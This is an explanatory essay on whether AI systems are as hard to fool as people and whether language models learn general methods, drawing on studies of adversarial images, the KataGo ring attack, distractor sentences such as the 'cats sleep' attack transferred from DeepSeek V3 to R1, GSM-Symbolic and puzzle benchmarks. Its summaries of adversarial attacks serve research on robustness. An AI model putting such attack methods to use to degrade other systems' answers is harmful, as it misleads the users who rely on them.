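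Researchers also disagree about how much people and networks have in common. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess how a machine had labelled adversarial images, ranging from television static to photographs of solid objects. They reported that the guesses were reliably better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people had made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When Dujmović and colleagues controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement between people and the machine fell to near chance. Predicting a machine's mistake is also different from making it. The two-picture experiments provide better evidence because their design controls for more of these explanations.

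### When a trained network designs the attack

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much stronger effects when they designed the changes using networks that had been through adversarial training, meaning the networks were trained on inputs that had fooled them. They showed people each altered picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories of animal. They limited the changes to a straight-line distance of 30 from the original, roughly equivalent to altering every colour value by 20 levels out of 255.

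At that limit, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal, close to the 89% expected from random guessing among nine animals. A second experiment shows that people were doing more than guessing. When the researchers altered pictures towards one chosen animal, people picked that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect, and the same was true of blending in part of a photograph of the chosen animal.

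The experiment also comes closest to a fair comparison between people and machines. Gaziv and colleagues could not search a person's brain for weaknesses, so they tested the images on a second network of the same type that they had not used to design them. Both the people and this second network therefore faced images designed to mislead a different network. The changes had to be about twice as strong to mislead people as often as this second network. This advantage is real, but much smaller than the one people had over the ordinary networks.

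It is less clear whether anyone was fooled. Some of the alterations may have been strong enough to turn a picture of a dog into a passable picture of a cat. The effect was about the same whether people looked for a tenth of a second or eight-tenths, but even the longer time is only enough to recognise an animal, not to study a picture. If people still saw a cat after examining the altered dog at leisure, it would be odd to call "cat" a mistake. In that case, the results may show that adversarially trained networks have learned to classify pictures roughly as people do, and that surprisingly small changes can alter what a picture shows.

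### Replaying a champion

All these experiments attacked people indirectly, whereas the adversary that beat KataGo could train against the program itself. Giving an attacker the same access to a person would take something like time travel. The attacker would play a Go champion, return to the moment before the game, and play again using what it had learned. After millions of repetitions, the attacker would know a great deal about the champion, who would remember none of the earlier games.

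Some people expect this to reveal a human blind spot. The champion might misunderstand some rare type of position and would then make the same mistake in every replay. The search is impractical because a million one-hour games would take 114 years of non-stop play and the champion would remember them.

Sceptics accept that some bizarre sequence of moves might beat a human champion. They doubt that an amateur could learn it as a simple plan, as Kellin Pelrine did with the attack on KataGo. People have always had good reasons to look for such tricks against one another, but apparently no one has found one in Go.

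People can still be exploited. Stage magicians learn tricks that mislead almost every adult who watches, and con artists make a living from such tricks. Chess players prepare openings for a particular opponent, and sometimes choose a weaker move because they expect that opponent to reply badly. These examples are less severe than KataGo's failure. A magician controls where the audience looks, which a Go player cannot do by placing stones. Chess preparation usually leads to positions that are difficult for anyone, while KataGo failed at something a beginner can do by counting.

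An attacker could run a partial version of the experiment by playing thousands of professionals and strong amateurs once each, since a new opponent would have no memory of the earlier games. This would find only weaknesses that many players share. But the ring attack works against several Go programs, so a comparable human weakness might also be shared.

### Recovering from a loss

The other reply to the thought experiment is that people do not fall for the same trick twice. That may be true, but the replay deliberately removes the chance to learn from the first trick. It tests how hard a system is to fool in a fixed state, which is a separate property from how quickly the system recovers once a trick has worked.

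Suppose a program and a professional player each lose 97% of games in which an opponent uses a trick they have not seen before. An attacker who knows ten such tricks plays 1,000 games against each of them. The program never changes, so it loses about 970. If the professional learns to avoid each trick after losing to it twice, the professional loses only about 20.

Optical illusions separate the two properties within a single person. Two lines of the same length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after someone measures them. A person who has measured the lines recovers from the illusion and gives the right answer, even though their visual system does not recover.

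People don't always recover so well. Some go back to a swindler who has already cheated them, or stay for years with a partner who manipulates them. Developers can also send a correction to every copy of a program, whereas a warning about a con artist has to reach each possible victim. But a correction may cover only the attack that prompted it, as with KataGo's retraining.

Both sides can therefore be right. A champion's understanding of Go might contain a flaw that only a million replays would reveal, and the champion might still correct it after one or two defeats. How robust a system is when it can't keep learning is evidence about whether it has learned its task correctly. The ability to correct a flaw after a defeat is closer to what most people mean by intelligence, and to Chollet's definition of it.

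### Capability and two kinds of robustness test

There are plausible arguments both for and against expecting robustness to improve with capability. A superintelligent system would presumably not fall for trivial changes to an image, and self-driving cars that cannot cope with unusual situations are arguably just not very capable yet. But a person who became resistant to poison would not become cleverer, and optical illusions still work on very intelligent people. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected arguments like these and concluded that none was a reliable guide, so they measured the relationship instead.

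For language models, they gave each model a capability score that summarised its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For image classifiers, they used ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each robustness test, using Spearman's correlation:

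$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^{\,2}}{n\,(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *dᵢ* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for robustness, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ (rho) is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Ren and colleagues write these values as percentages.

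| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that image classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Questions chosen because they fooled earlier language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Questions with typing errors, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences, aimed at earlier models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Questions with word changes aimed at somewhat later models | 45.8% |
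| Projected gradient descent | Small changes to photographs, computed afresh for each classifier | −41.8% |

The first four are fixed collections. Their makers looked for inputs that fooled the models of the time, and later models are tested on the same inputs. A more capable model usually does better, partly because nobody chose the inputs to exploit its particular weaknesses. On AdvGLUE, the alterations hardly seem to affect the ranking. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 65.5% with the alterations and 61.7% for the same types of question unaltered, so the test was mostly measuring whether a model could answer the questions.

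Projected gradient descent starts from a photograph and searches for small changes that increase the classifier's error, keeping the total change within a set limit. It looks for the changes that work best against each classifier, so the attack improves along with the defence. An ordinary adult and a strong model would both do well on a fixed list of trick questions, but their scores would not show what mistakes a determined opponent could find.

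The negative correlation could come from adversarial training, which all 63 classifiers in that comparison had been through. This training often lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, so classifiers trained harder against attacks may be more robust but less accurate, whatever the effect of capability. The correlation therefore does not show that capability makes systems easier to fool. Among language models, the more capable ones were also slightly worse at resisting attacks on their safety training.

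The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations are now mainly of historical interest. The difference between fixed tests and fresh searches should last longer, because it comes from how the tests work. A company that reports a high score on an old adversarial benchmark has shown that its model resists attacks developed against other models.

Veerabadran and colleagues cite findings that networks become more robust as their training sets grow and when developers train them on several tasks at once. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, argued that greater capability often improves robustness but does not guarantee it, as KataGo had shown. It also allowed that people might have adversarial inputs, which would be harder to find because human experiments are expensive and nobody can read a brain's parameters.

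The same essay estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transformed society, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It deliberately set a modest standard, under which the problem would count as solved if attackers could not in practice cause a catastrophe, even if they could still trick a system into somewhat worse deals. The estimates are subjective and more than three years old.

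### The record for robust image classifiers

Image classification provides the longest record of attempts to make networks robust. Researchers often use CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and let an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The usual attack, AutoAttack, combines four search methods. The best undefended classifiers get almost every unaltered picture right, but an undefended network typically gets almost none right under such an attack.

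*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported a classifier that got 73.71% of images right under attack, about 3 percentage points better than the previous record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that classifier first on RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers. The 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the same ranking all date from 2018 to 2024. Further progress may have become difficult, or researchers may have moved on to language models.

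The 2024 study also found that larger networks, more and better training data, and more computation all improved robustness, but with diminishing returns. The trend suggested that robustness would level off at about 90%, however much computation was added.

To find out why, the researchers showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best classifier. People also failed on many of them, and the researchers estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some of the attacks had changed a picture so much that its original label was no longer right, so a perfect score would require a classifier to give answers that people would consider wrong.

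On this estimate, the record holder is about 16 percentage points below people, a smaller gap than the 26 points between it and a perfect score. The comparison still favours people, because the attack looked for pictures that fooled the classifier rather than a person. The human experiment was also small. A classifier with ten categories is not a candidate for AGI, so the record mainly shows that adversarial training can close a large part of the gap when developers target a specific type of attack.

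### More time to think

People were easiest to fool when they had only a fraction of a second to look. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that with more time, the brain can use its feedback connections to check a first impression, which may make people more robust. Alternatively, they suggested, people who take their time may be just as vulnerable to some other kind of image, which attacks designed on networks without feedback don't find.

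Language models that reason before answering allow a similar test, because developers can change how long the models reason. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied the amount of computation the models used per answer. They did not train the models on the attacks. Attacks generally succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. In some important cases, though, more reasoning did not help.

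This is a better result than KataGo's, where more search reduced losses only slowly. One possible reason is that a model that reasons in words can identify and ignore irrelevant parts of a question, whereas KataGo's search keeps relying on the same mistaken estimates.

Irrelevant text also caused problems for reasoning models. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev and colleagues (2025) added short, unrelated sentences to the end of mathematics problems. One of these, which said that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. This is the same kind of failure as in Marcus's example of the irrelevant sentence about Jeff Dean.

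The researchers found these sentences by searching on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, then used them against DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons at length. The attack carried over, much as alterations designed on networks carried over to people. An attacker may therefore not need access to the strongest model to find some of its weaknesses.

How much a doubled error rate matters depends on the original rate. If a model normally gets 2% of problems wrong, the sentence about cats would raise this to 4%, and most users would never notice. If it normally gets 30% wrong, the increase to 60% would make it useless. Because the sentence works on problems in general, anyone can add it without knowing the answer or understanding the mathematics.

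We would expect an adult who understood a problem to ignore the sentence about cats, but people also make mistakes when a question contains distracting details. A proper comparison would give people and models the same problems, with and without the added sentence, and measure how much each group's error rate rose. It should also use new sentences, found by searching on a current model. o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 have since been replaced, and a newer model that ignores the sentence about cats may only show that it can pass an old test.

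### Parity with people

No criterion for general intelligence can reasonably require that a system have no adversarial inputs. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a theorem that applies to any rule for sorting all possible images of *n* by *n* pixels into classes. For every class except one, changing a number of pixels roughly proportional to *n* is enough to move almost any image in the class into a different class. An image has *n*² pixels, so the share that an attacker has to change shrinks as images get larger.

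The theorem would apply to a person who always gave the same answer to the same image. It rules out any classifier, human or machine, that is robust on every possible image. But almost all possible images are meaningless static, and recognisable photographs are such a tiny fraction of the total that they could all be among the exceptions. Some of the changes might also alter what a picture really shows.

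That leaves the weaker requirement, that a system be about as hard to fool as an ordinary person when attackers have the same access to both. The vision experiments suggest further conditions. The person and the system should have the same time to respond. If attackers can't search the person's brain for weaknesses, they should design their attack on a stand-in instead of the system itself. People with no time pressure should also judge whether each altered input still has its original answer.

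Ordinary image networks fail this test badly, as the results of Elsayed and colleagues show. Networks with adversarial training come much closer to passing. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, the changes needed to fool them were about half as large as those needed to fool people. KataGo also fails, since amateur players can recognize the plan that beats it.

A test of a language model would also have to measure how well it recovers from mistakes. Testers could use one model to find misleading questions, put them to a different model and a group of people, explain each mistake, and try new variations on both. If the model was as hard to mislead as the people and needed no more explanations than they did, it would meet the standard, even if someone with unlimited attempts could eventually find a question that misled it.

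## Do current models learn general methods or solutions to particular problems?

KataGo misjudges large rings because its shortcut for counting liberties gave the right result in almost every game it trained on. Some critics think today's language models have the same problem on a much larger scale. They believe that a model that solves olympiad problems and writes software has learned a vast number of partial solutions, each of which works on some range of familiar problems, but few methods that work outside those ranges.

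### Why training might favour partial solutions

The argument is that training adjusts a model's parameters in whatever way reduces its errors on the problems supplied, whether or not the change amounts to understanding. A model with spare capacity can often reduce its errors by storing another special case. It will learn a general method only if that takes less capacity than storing the cases, or if no collection of special cases is enough.

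If a model were trained on only 50 sums, the most compact solution would be to memorize the 50 answers. But there are a million ways to pair two numbers between 0 and 999, and a procedure for adding digits and carrying takes up far less room than a table of a million answers. Between these extremes, a model might learn rules that each cover many sums, for instance that two numbers ending in 5 add up to a number ending in 0.

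Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) argued in *GSM-Symbolic* that language models probably solve a problem by finding the most similar reasoning steps in their training data. They accepted that this goes beyond memorising words, since models can match fairly abstract steps, but they did not consider it formal reasoning.

The argument also implies that a model will learn a general method when its training problems are so varied that learning special cases is too inefficient. It therefore can't show that models lack general methods, but it does give a reason to doubt that a high score proves they have one. Whether a model has learned a general method has to be settled separately for each task.

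### Three things called a general method

People sometimes use "general method" to mean a general training procedure. Much the same procedure can train one network to play Go and another to classify photographs. This is little evidence that either network is general, since the Go network cannot classify photographs.

A general method can also be an exact algorithm, which gives the right answer in every case of one kind of problem. Examples include long addition and, in Go, counting a group's liberties by tracing its stones. A pocket calculator contains several exact algorithms but is not considered intelligent.

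In the most ambitious sense, a general method is a way of tackling unfamiliar problems. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to build one in the late 1950s with a program called the General Problem Solver. It compared the current situation with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. If something prevented that action, removing the obstacle became the next goal. In their example, a parent wants to take a child to nursery school but the car won't start, so the parent needs a new battery. The program solved the Tower of Hanoi and a river-crossing puzzle, both of which reappear in a recent dispute about language models. But people first had to put each puzzle into a form the program could use, which was often the hard part.

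A system can have exact algorithms, as a calculator does, without being able to tackle unfamiliar problems. Conversely, a good engineer may often make mistakes in long division and still work out how to repair a machine she has never seen. Chollet's definition of intelligence is about the engineer's ability, whereas most of the experiments on language models test for exact algorithms.

### Changing the details of school mathematics

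A pupil who can work out the cost of a phone call at one price per minute should be able to do it at another. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested language models on this kind of change by taking 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics questions, and writing 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, such as a discount on large phone bills, and versions with an irrelevant remark added.

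These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the 25 models:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

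Changing the names and numbers in the questions had little effect on the stronger models' scores. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. Critics argued that the comparison used the wrong statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that the difference is not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

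The irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues then showed models eight solved versions of the same question without the remark. Some weaker models improved a good deal, but other models, including some that did well on ordinary questions, did not.

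Some of these questions are unfair. In one about how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, o1-preview left out the donated items. A person might do the same, because school questions rarely contain useless information, but the researchers did not test people. Other mistakes are harder to excuse. In a question that gave the current prices of school supplies and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before, o1-preview applied the reduction and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

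A training experiment supports the critics more directly. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 questions with one extra condition. The model got slightly better at new questions of that kind and worse at questions with two extra conditions. A model that had learned to work through conditions one by one should have improved at both.

But newer models had less trouble. Adding two conditions cut Phi-3-mini's score by more than half but did not lower the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The irrelevant remark lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 percentage points and o1-preview's by about 15. If pattern matching were a fixed limit on language models, reasoning before answering should not have helped so much. All these models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published results from the same test for 2026 models. The weakness persisted into 2025,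 when an irrelevant sentence about cats could still make DeepSeek R1 answer incorrectly.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change the task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu, Qiu and colleagues instead changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. They called the altered versions counterfactual tasks, and chose them so that the same general procedure would work on the original and altered versions.

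Addition in base 9 is an example. In ordinary base 10 addition, people carry when a column reaches ten, but in base 9 they carry when it reaches nine. To add 34 and 28 in base 9, a person adds 4 and 8 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over. They write 3 and carry 1. The other column is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63, not 62 as in base 10. Anyone who understands carrying can do this, perhaps slowly.

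GPT-4 had much more trouble with the altered tasks, even with an instruction to work step by step:

| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Correct, usual | Correct, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Say what a program will output | Positions in a list start at 0 | Positions start at 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Give the positions of three objects | Normal compass directions | Directions turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% |
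| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises fit common sense | Premises contradict it | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 easier questions to check whether it had misinterpreted the new rules. When asked which number comes next in base 9, it was right 90% of the time, so it seems to have learned the rule but often failed to apply it in longer calculations. In those calculations it did better in base 8, with 60.2%, although base 9 is closer to ordinary arithmetic. The likely explanation is that its training data contained more base 8, which is more common in computing.

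However, a model that had only memorised base-10 sums would get almost nothing right in base 9, and GPT-4 got 38.6% right. After seeing 16 worked examples, it got 88.4% right, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Some of what it had learned about addition evidently carried over, and a few examples were enough to make up most of the difference, which is a good sign by Chollet's standard.

On most tasks, models that did well with the usual rules also tended to do well with the altered ones. Wu and colleagues therefore concluded that reasoning and reciting are "not a dichotomy" and can coexist in different proportions. They did not compare the models with people, but they suspected that people would also do worse with altered rules under time pressure and could recover if they had time to think.

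These results are for 2023 models. If a 2026 model did well in base 9, the result would be hard to interpret because its training might have included base-9 problems. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be sure how rare their altered rules were in the training data, and this uncertainty grows as developers generate more training problems.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested newer models on a different kind of "what if" question. In a simplified example, a program adds a secret number to whatever the user enters. It returned 10 for 3, and the question is what it would have returned for 5. The solver has to work out that the secret number is 7, then add it to 5 to get 12. The paper reports that two reasoning models, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, were almost perfect at running programs forwards with a changed value, but got fewer than half of the questions right when they also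 had to work backwards. This suggests a gap between following a program and reasoning about it. It is weaker evidence that the models learned solutions to particular problems, since the extra step makes the question harder for anyone.

### The dispute over puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. One exact algorithm works for any number of disks. It moves all the disks except the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the others on top of it. The first and last steps are each the same puzzle with one fewer disk.

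The puzzle's difficulty can be raised one disk at a time, so it is a simple test of whether a model has this algorithm. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used it and three other puzzles to test reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models solved small versions but almost never solved versions beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude began to fail at about eight disks. Near the sizes where they began to fail, the models also reasoned less instead of more, although most were still well below their output limits.

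Two other findings are harder to reconcile with the view that the models had the general algorithm. Performance did not improve when the researchers included the algorithm in the question. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. It solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, yet failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few of the larger river-crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

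The river-crossing puzzle has pairs of people, each made up of an actor and an agent. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat when there were more than three pairs. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, pointed out that the puzzle can't be solved with that boat for six or more pairs. The models were marked wrong for not solving these unsolvable cases, so those results aren't evidence about their reasoning.

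Lawsen also argued that models stopped early because the list of moves was too long for their output limit. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one.

The output limit cannot explain everything, since the collapse came well before 12 disks, as Lawsen conceded. Lawsen argued that the models misestimated how much room they had. The program shows that the models could produce an exact algorithm, but this one appears in many programming textbooks, so they could have recalled it rather than worked it out.

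Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then giving it the new position and asking it to continue. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and struggled with as few as four disks. They often made legal moves back and forth without finishing.

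On river-crossing puzzles that have a solution, Gemini did far better than the original results suggested. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four people, but had trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The larger puzzle is simpler because one pair can stay in the boat and take the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings. With a boat for three, there is no such routine, and the solver has to search. Gemini could therefore find a simple routine and repeat it for a long time, but was weaker at finding a short sequence of tightly restricted moves.

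A model that has the right method might still fail. If it makes each move correctly 99% of the time, it has a 73% chance of completing the 31 moves for five disks but only an 8% chance of completing the 255 moves for eight. A graph of these results would look like a sudden collapse in reasoning, even though the model's accuracy on each move stayed the same. People also make mistakes, but they can look at the disks, notice an illegal move and undo it. Lawsen objected to such calculations because they assume that a model cannot correct itself.

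It seems that the models of early 2025 could often state an algorithm but not reliably carry it out. This matters less for a system that can write a program and run it, as GPT-6 Astra did to find routes through ARC-AGI-3 mazes. The Tower of Hanoi would no longer be much of a test for such a system, because it could solve the puzzle with a program regardless of what it understood.

### Two ways of adding

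Researchers can sometimes examine what a network does internally instead of guessing from its scores. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues did this with a small network they had trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again at 12.

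There are 12,769 possible pairs of hours on the larger clock, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. At first it memorised those pairs and got nearly all the others wrong. Much later in training, it began to get the others right as well. The researchers found that it had learned to represent each number as an angle and to combine the angles using trigonometry. With slightly simplified symbols, the network gives each possible answer *c* the score

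$$S(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two numbers, and *k* takes a few values that the network learned during training. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

Using several values of *k* helps separate the right answer from the others. On the ordinary clock, with *k* = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the hours on either side score 0.87, so a small error could produce the wrong answer. If the network adds a second cosine with *k* = 5, the right answer scores 2 and no other hour scores more than 1.

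The network learned this method partly because its training penalised large parameters, and so penalised the memorised table more than the general method. The argument about partial solutions allows for this exception, in which training favours the general method. The method is general only in a narrow sense, since the network can't add on a clock with 114 hours.

Large language models seem to add by combining many simple rules, rather than by using an exact algorithm or a memorised table. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined several models, including Llama 3. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and make certain answers more likely. In a hypothetical example, a model has to add 47 and 38. One group of neurons favours answers between 80 and 89, and another favours answers that end in 5. Only 85 fits both.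 When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, the model made more mistakes on sums with that pattern. They called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

The comparison is not quite fair, because the small network only did addition, while arithmetic is a tiny part of what a language model learns. The study also looked at answers that the model gives without writing out any steps. A model that writes out long addition column by column can add numbers of any length using only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. It doesn't matter much whether it uses a heuristic for each column, as long as the result is right. Children also memorise these sums before they learn the written method.

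### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A collection of heuristics can also make excellent predictions but be useless for a closely related task. For example, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict where a planet would go next. All these paths follow Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

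The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force on a planet, and used a program to find a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different, meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems, rather than Newton's law. The model had apparently learned to predict how orbits continue without learning what causes them.

The model's original training on orbits didn't require it to learn about forces. Johannes Kepler could also predict the positions of planets before Newton was born, using the rule that they move in ellipses, and nobody thinks he was unintelligent. But Newton's law also predicts the path of a cannonball, which Kepler's rule can't, so the difference matters if the aim is to handle new tasks, even when both predict orbits equally well. However, a model trained only on orbits is a poor proxy for a large language model, whose training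 data includes many descriptions of Newton's law and which can use the law when a question requires it.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems can test the claim that models only match problems to known solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute, has a set of 68 such problems called the FrontierMath Erdős set. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. It cannot have found these answers in its training data unless someone had already published a solution that others overlooked.

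The pass rate of 3%, or two problems out of 68, is the wrong way to judge the result, because the set was made up of problems that mathematicians had not solved. Most people with a degree in mathematics would probably solve none. Solving two is strong evidence against the crude version of the critics' argument, that a model can do only what somebody has already shown it. The 66 failures don't show that the model lacks general methods, since people have also failed on those problems.

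Critics can reply that mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for AI models. Computers can check many answers and formal proofs, so developers can train a model on very many problems and reward it whenever it succeeds. A new proof may also combine familiar techniques in a new way. A model that knew 1,000 techniques could form almost 500,000 pairs of them, and might find one that nobody had tried.

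This reply is right about training but proves less than it seems to. Human mathematicians also mostly combine known techniques, and choosing the right ones is a large part of their skill. A model that had to try all 500,000 pairs would be searching blindly, while one that picked a promising pair after a few attempts would be working more like a mathematician. We can't tell from the number of solved problems which of these a model did, or whether the same ability would work in law or management, where nobody can check an answer in seconds.

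### How sharp is the contrast?

A large enough collection of heuristics may become a general method. Suppose one rule gives the correct last digit of the sum for every pair of numbers, and another always gives a range of ten consecutive numbers that contains the sum. Each rule is incomplete, but together they give the exact answer, because only one number in the range has the right last digit. A system with these two rules can reasonably be said to add. The objection to heuristics is strongest when the collection has gaps that the system cannot detect.

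People also rely on heuristics but, unlike KataGo, can usually switch to a slower method when an estimate looks wrong. Language models that reason before answering can do this to some extent, which may be why o1-preview was less affected than GPT-4o by irrelevant remarks.

One model may also hold partial solutions and a general method at the same time. In Nanda's small network, the trigonometric method was already forming while the network still relied on memorised answers, and the memorised part faded later. GPT-4's results in base 9 suggest a similar mixture, though nobody looked inside the model to check. Beger and colleagues asked models for the rules behind grid puzzles and found that the same model gave the intended rule for some puzzles and an accidental one for others. It is more useful to ask how often such a model relies on each kind of solution, and whether the proportion is changing,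 than to ask which kind of system it is.

### Which predictions differ

If a model mainly uses partial solutions, its accuracy on different versions of a task should depend on how common each version is in the training data, even among versions that people find equally hard. GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9, which fits this pattern. A model with an exact algorithm should do about equally well in both.

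A model that has learned a general method from its mistakes should improve on related problems that it did not train on. If it has only learned another special case, it should improve only on problems close to the training examples, as happened with Phi-3.5 and with KataGo when it was trained on ring attacks.

The two views differ most in their predictions for subjects in which developers have done little training. If models are learning general methods, training in mathematics and programming should also make them better at unrelated work. If they are learning solutions area by area, they should improve most where developers put in the most effort, with large gains where answers can be checked automatically and small gains elsewhere.

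Inferring a permanent limit from a gap between two tests is risky. In early 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* noted that every type of system did much worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and took this as a sign of fundamental limitations in combining rules. By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored above 90% on both. Critics can say that developers had trained their models for the newer test, which may be true. But if they treat every failure as evidence for their view and attribute every success to training, no result could be evidence against it.
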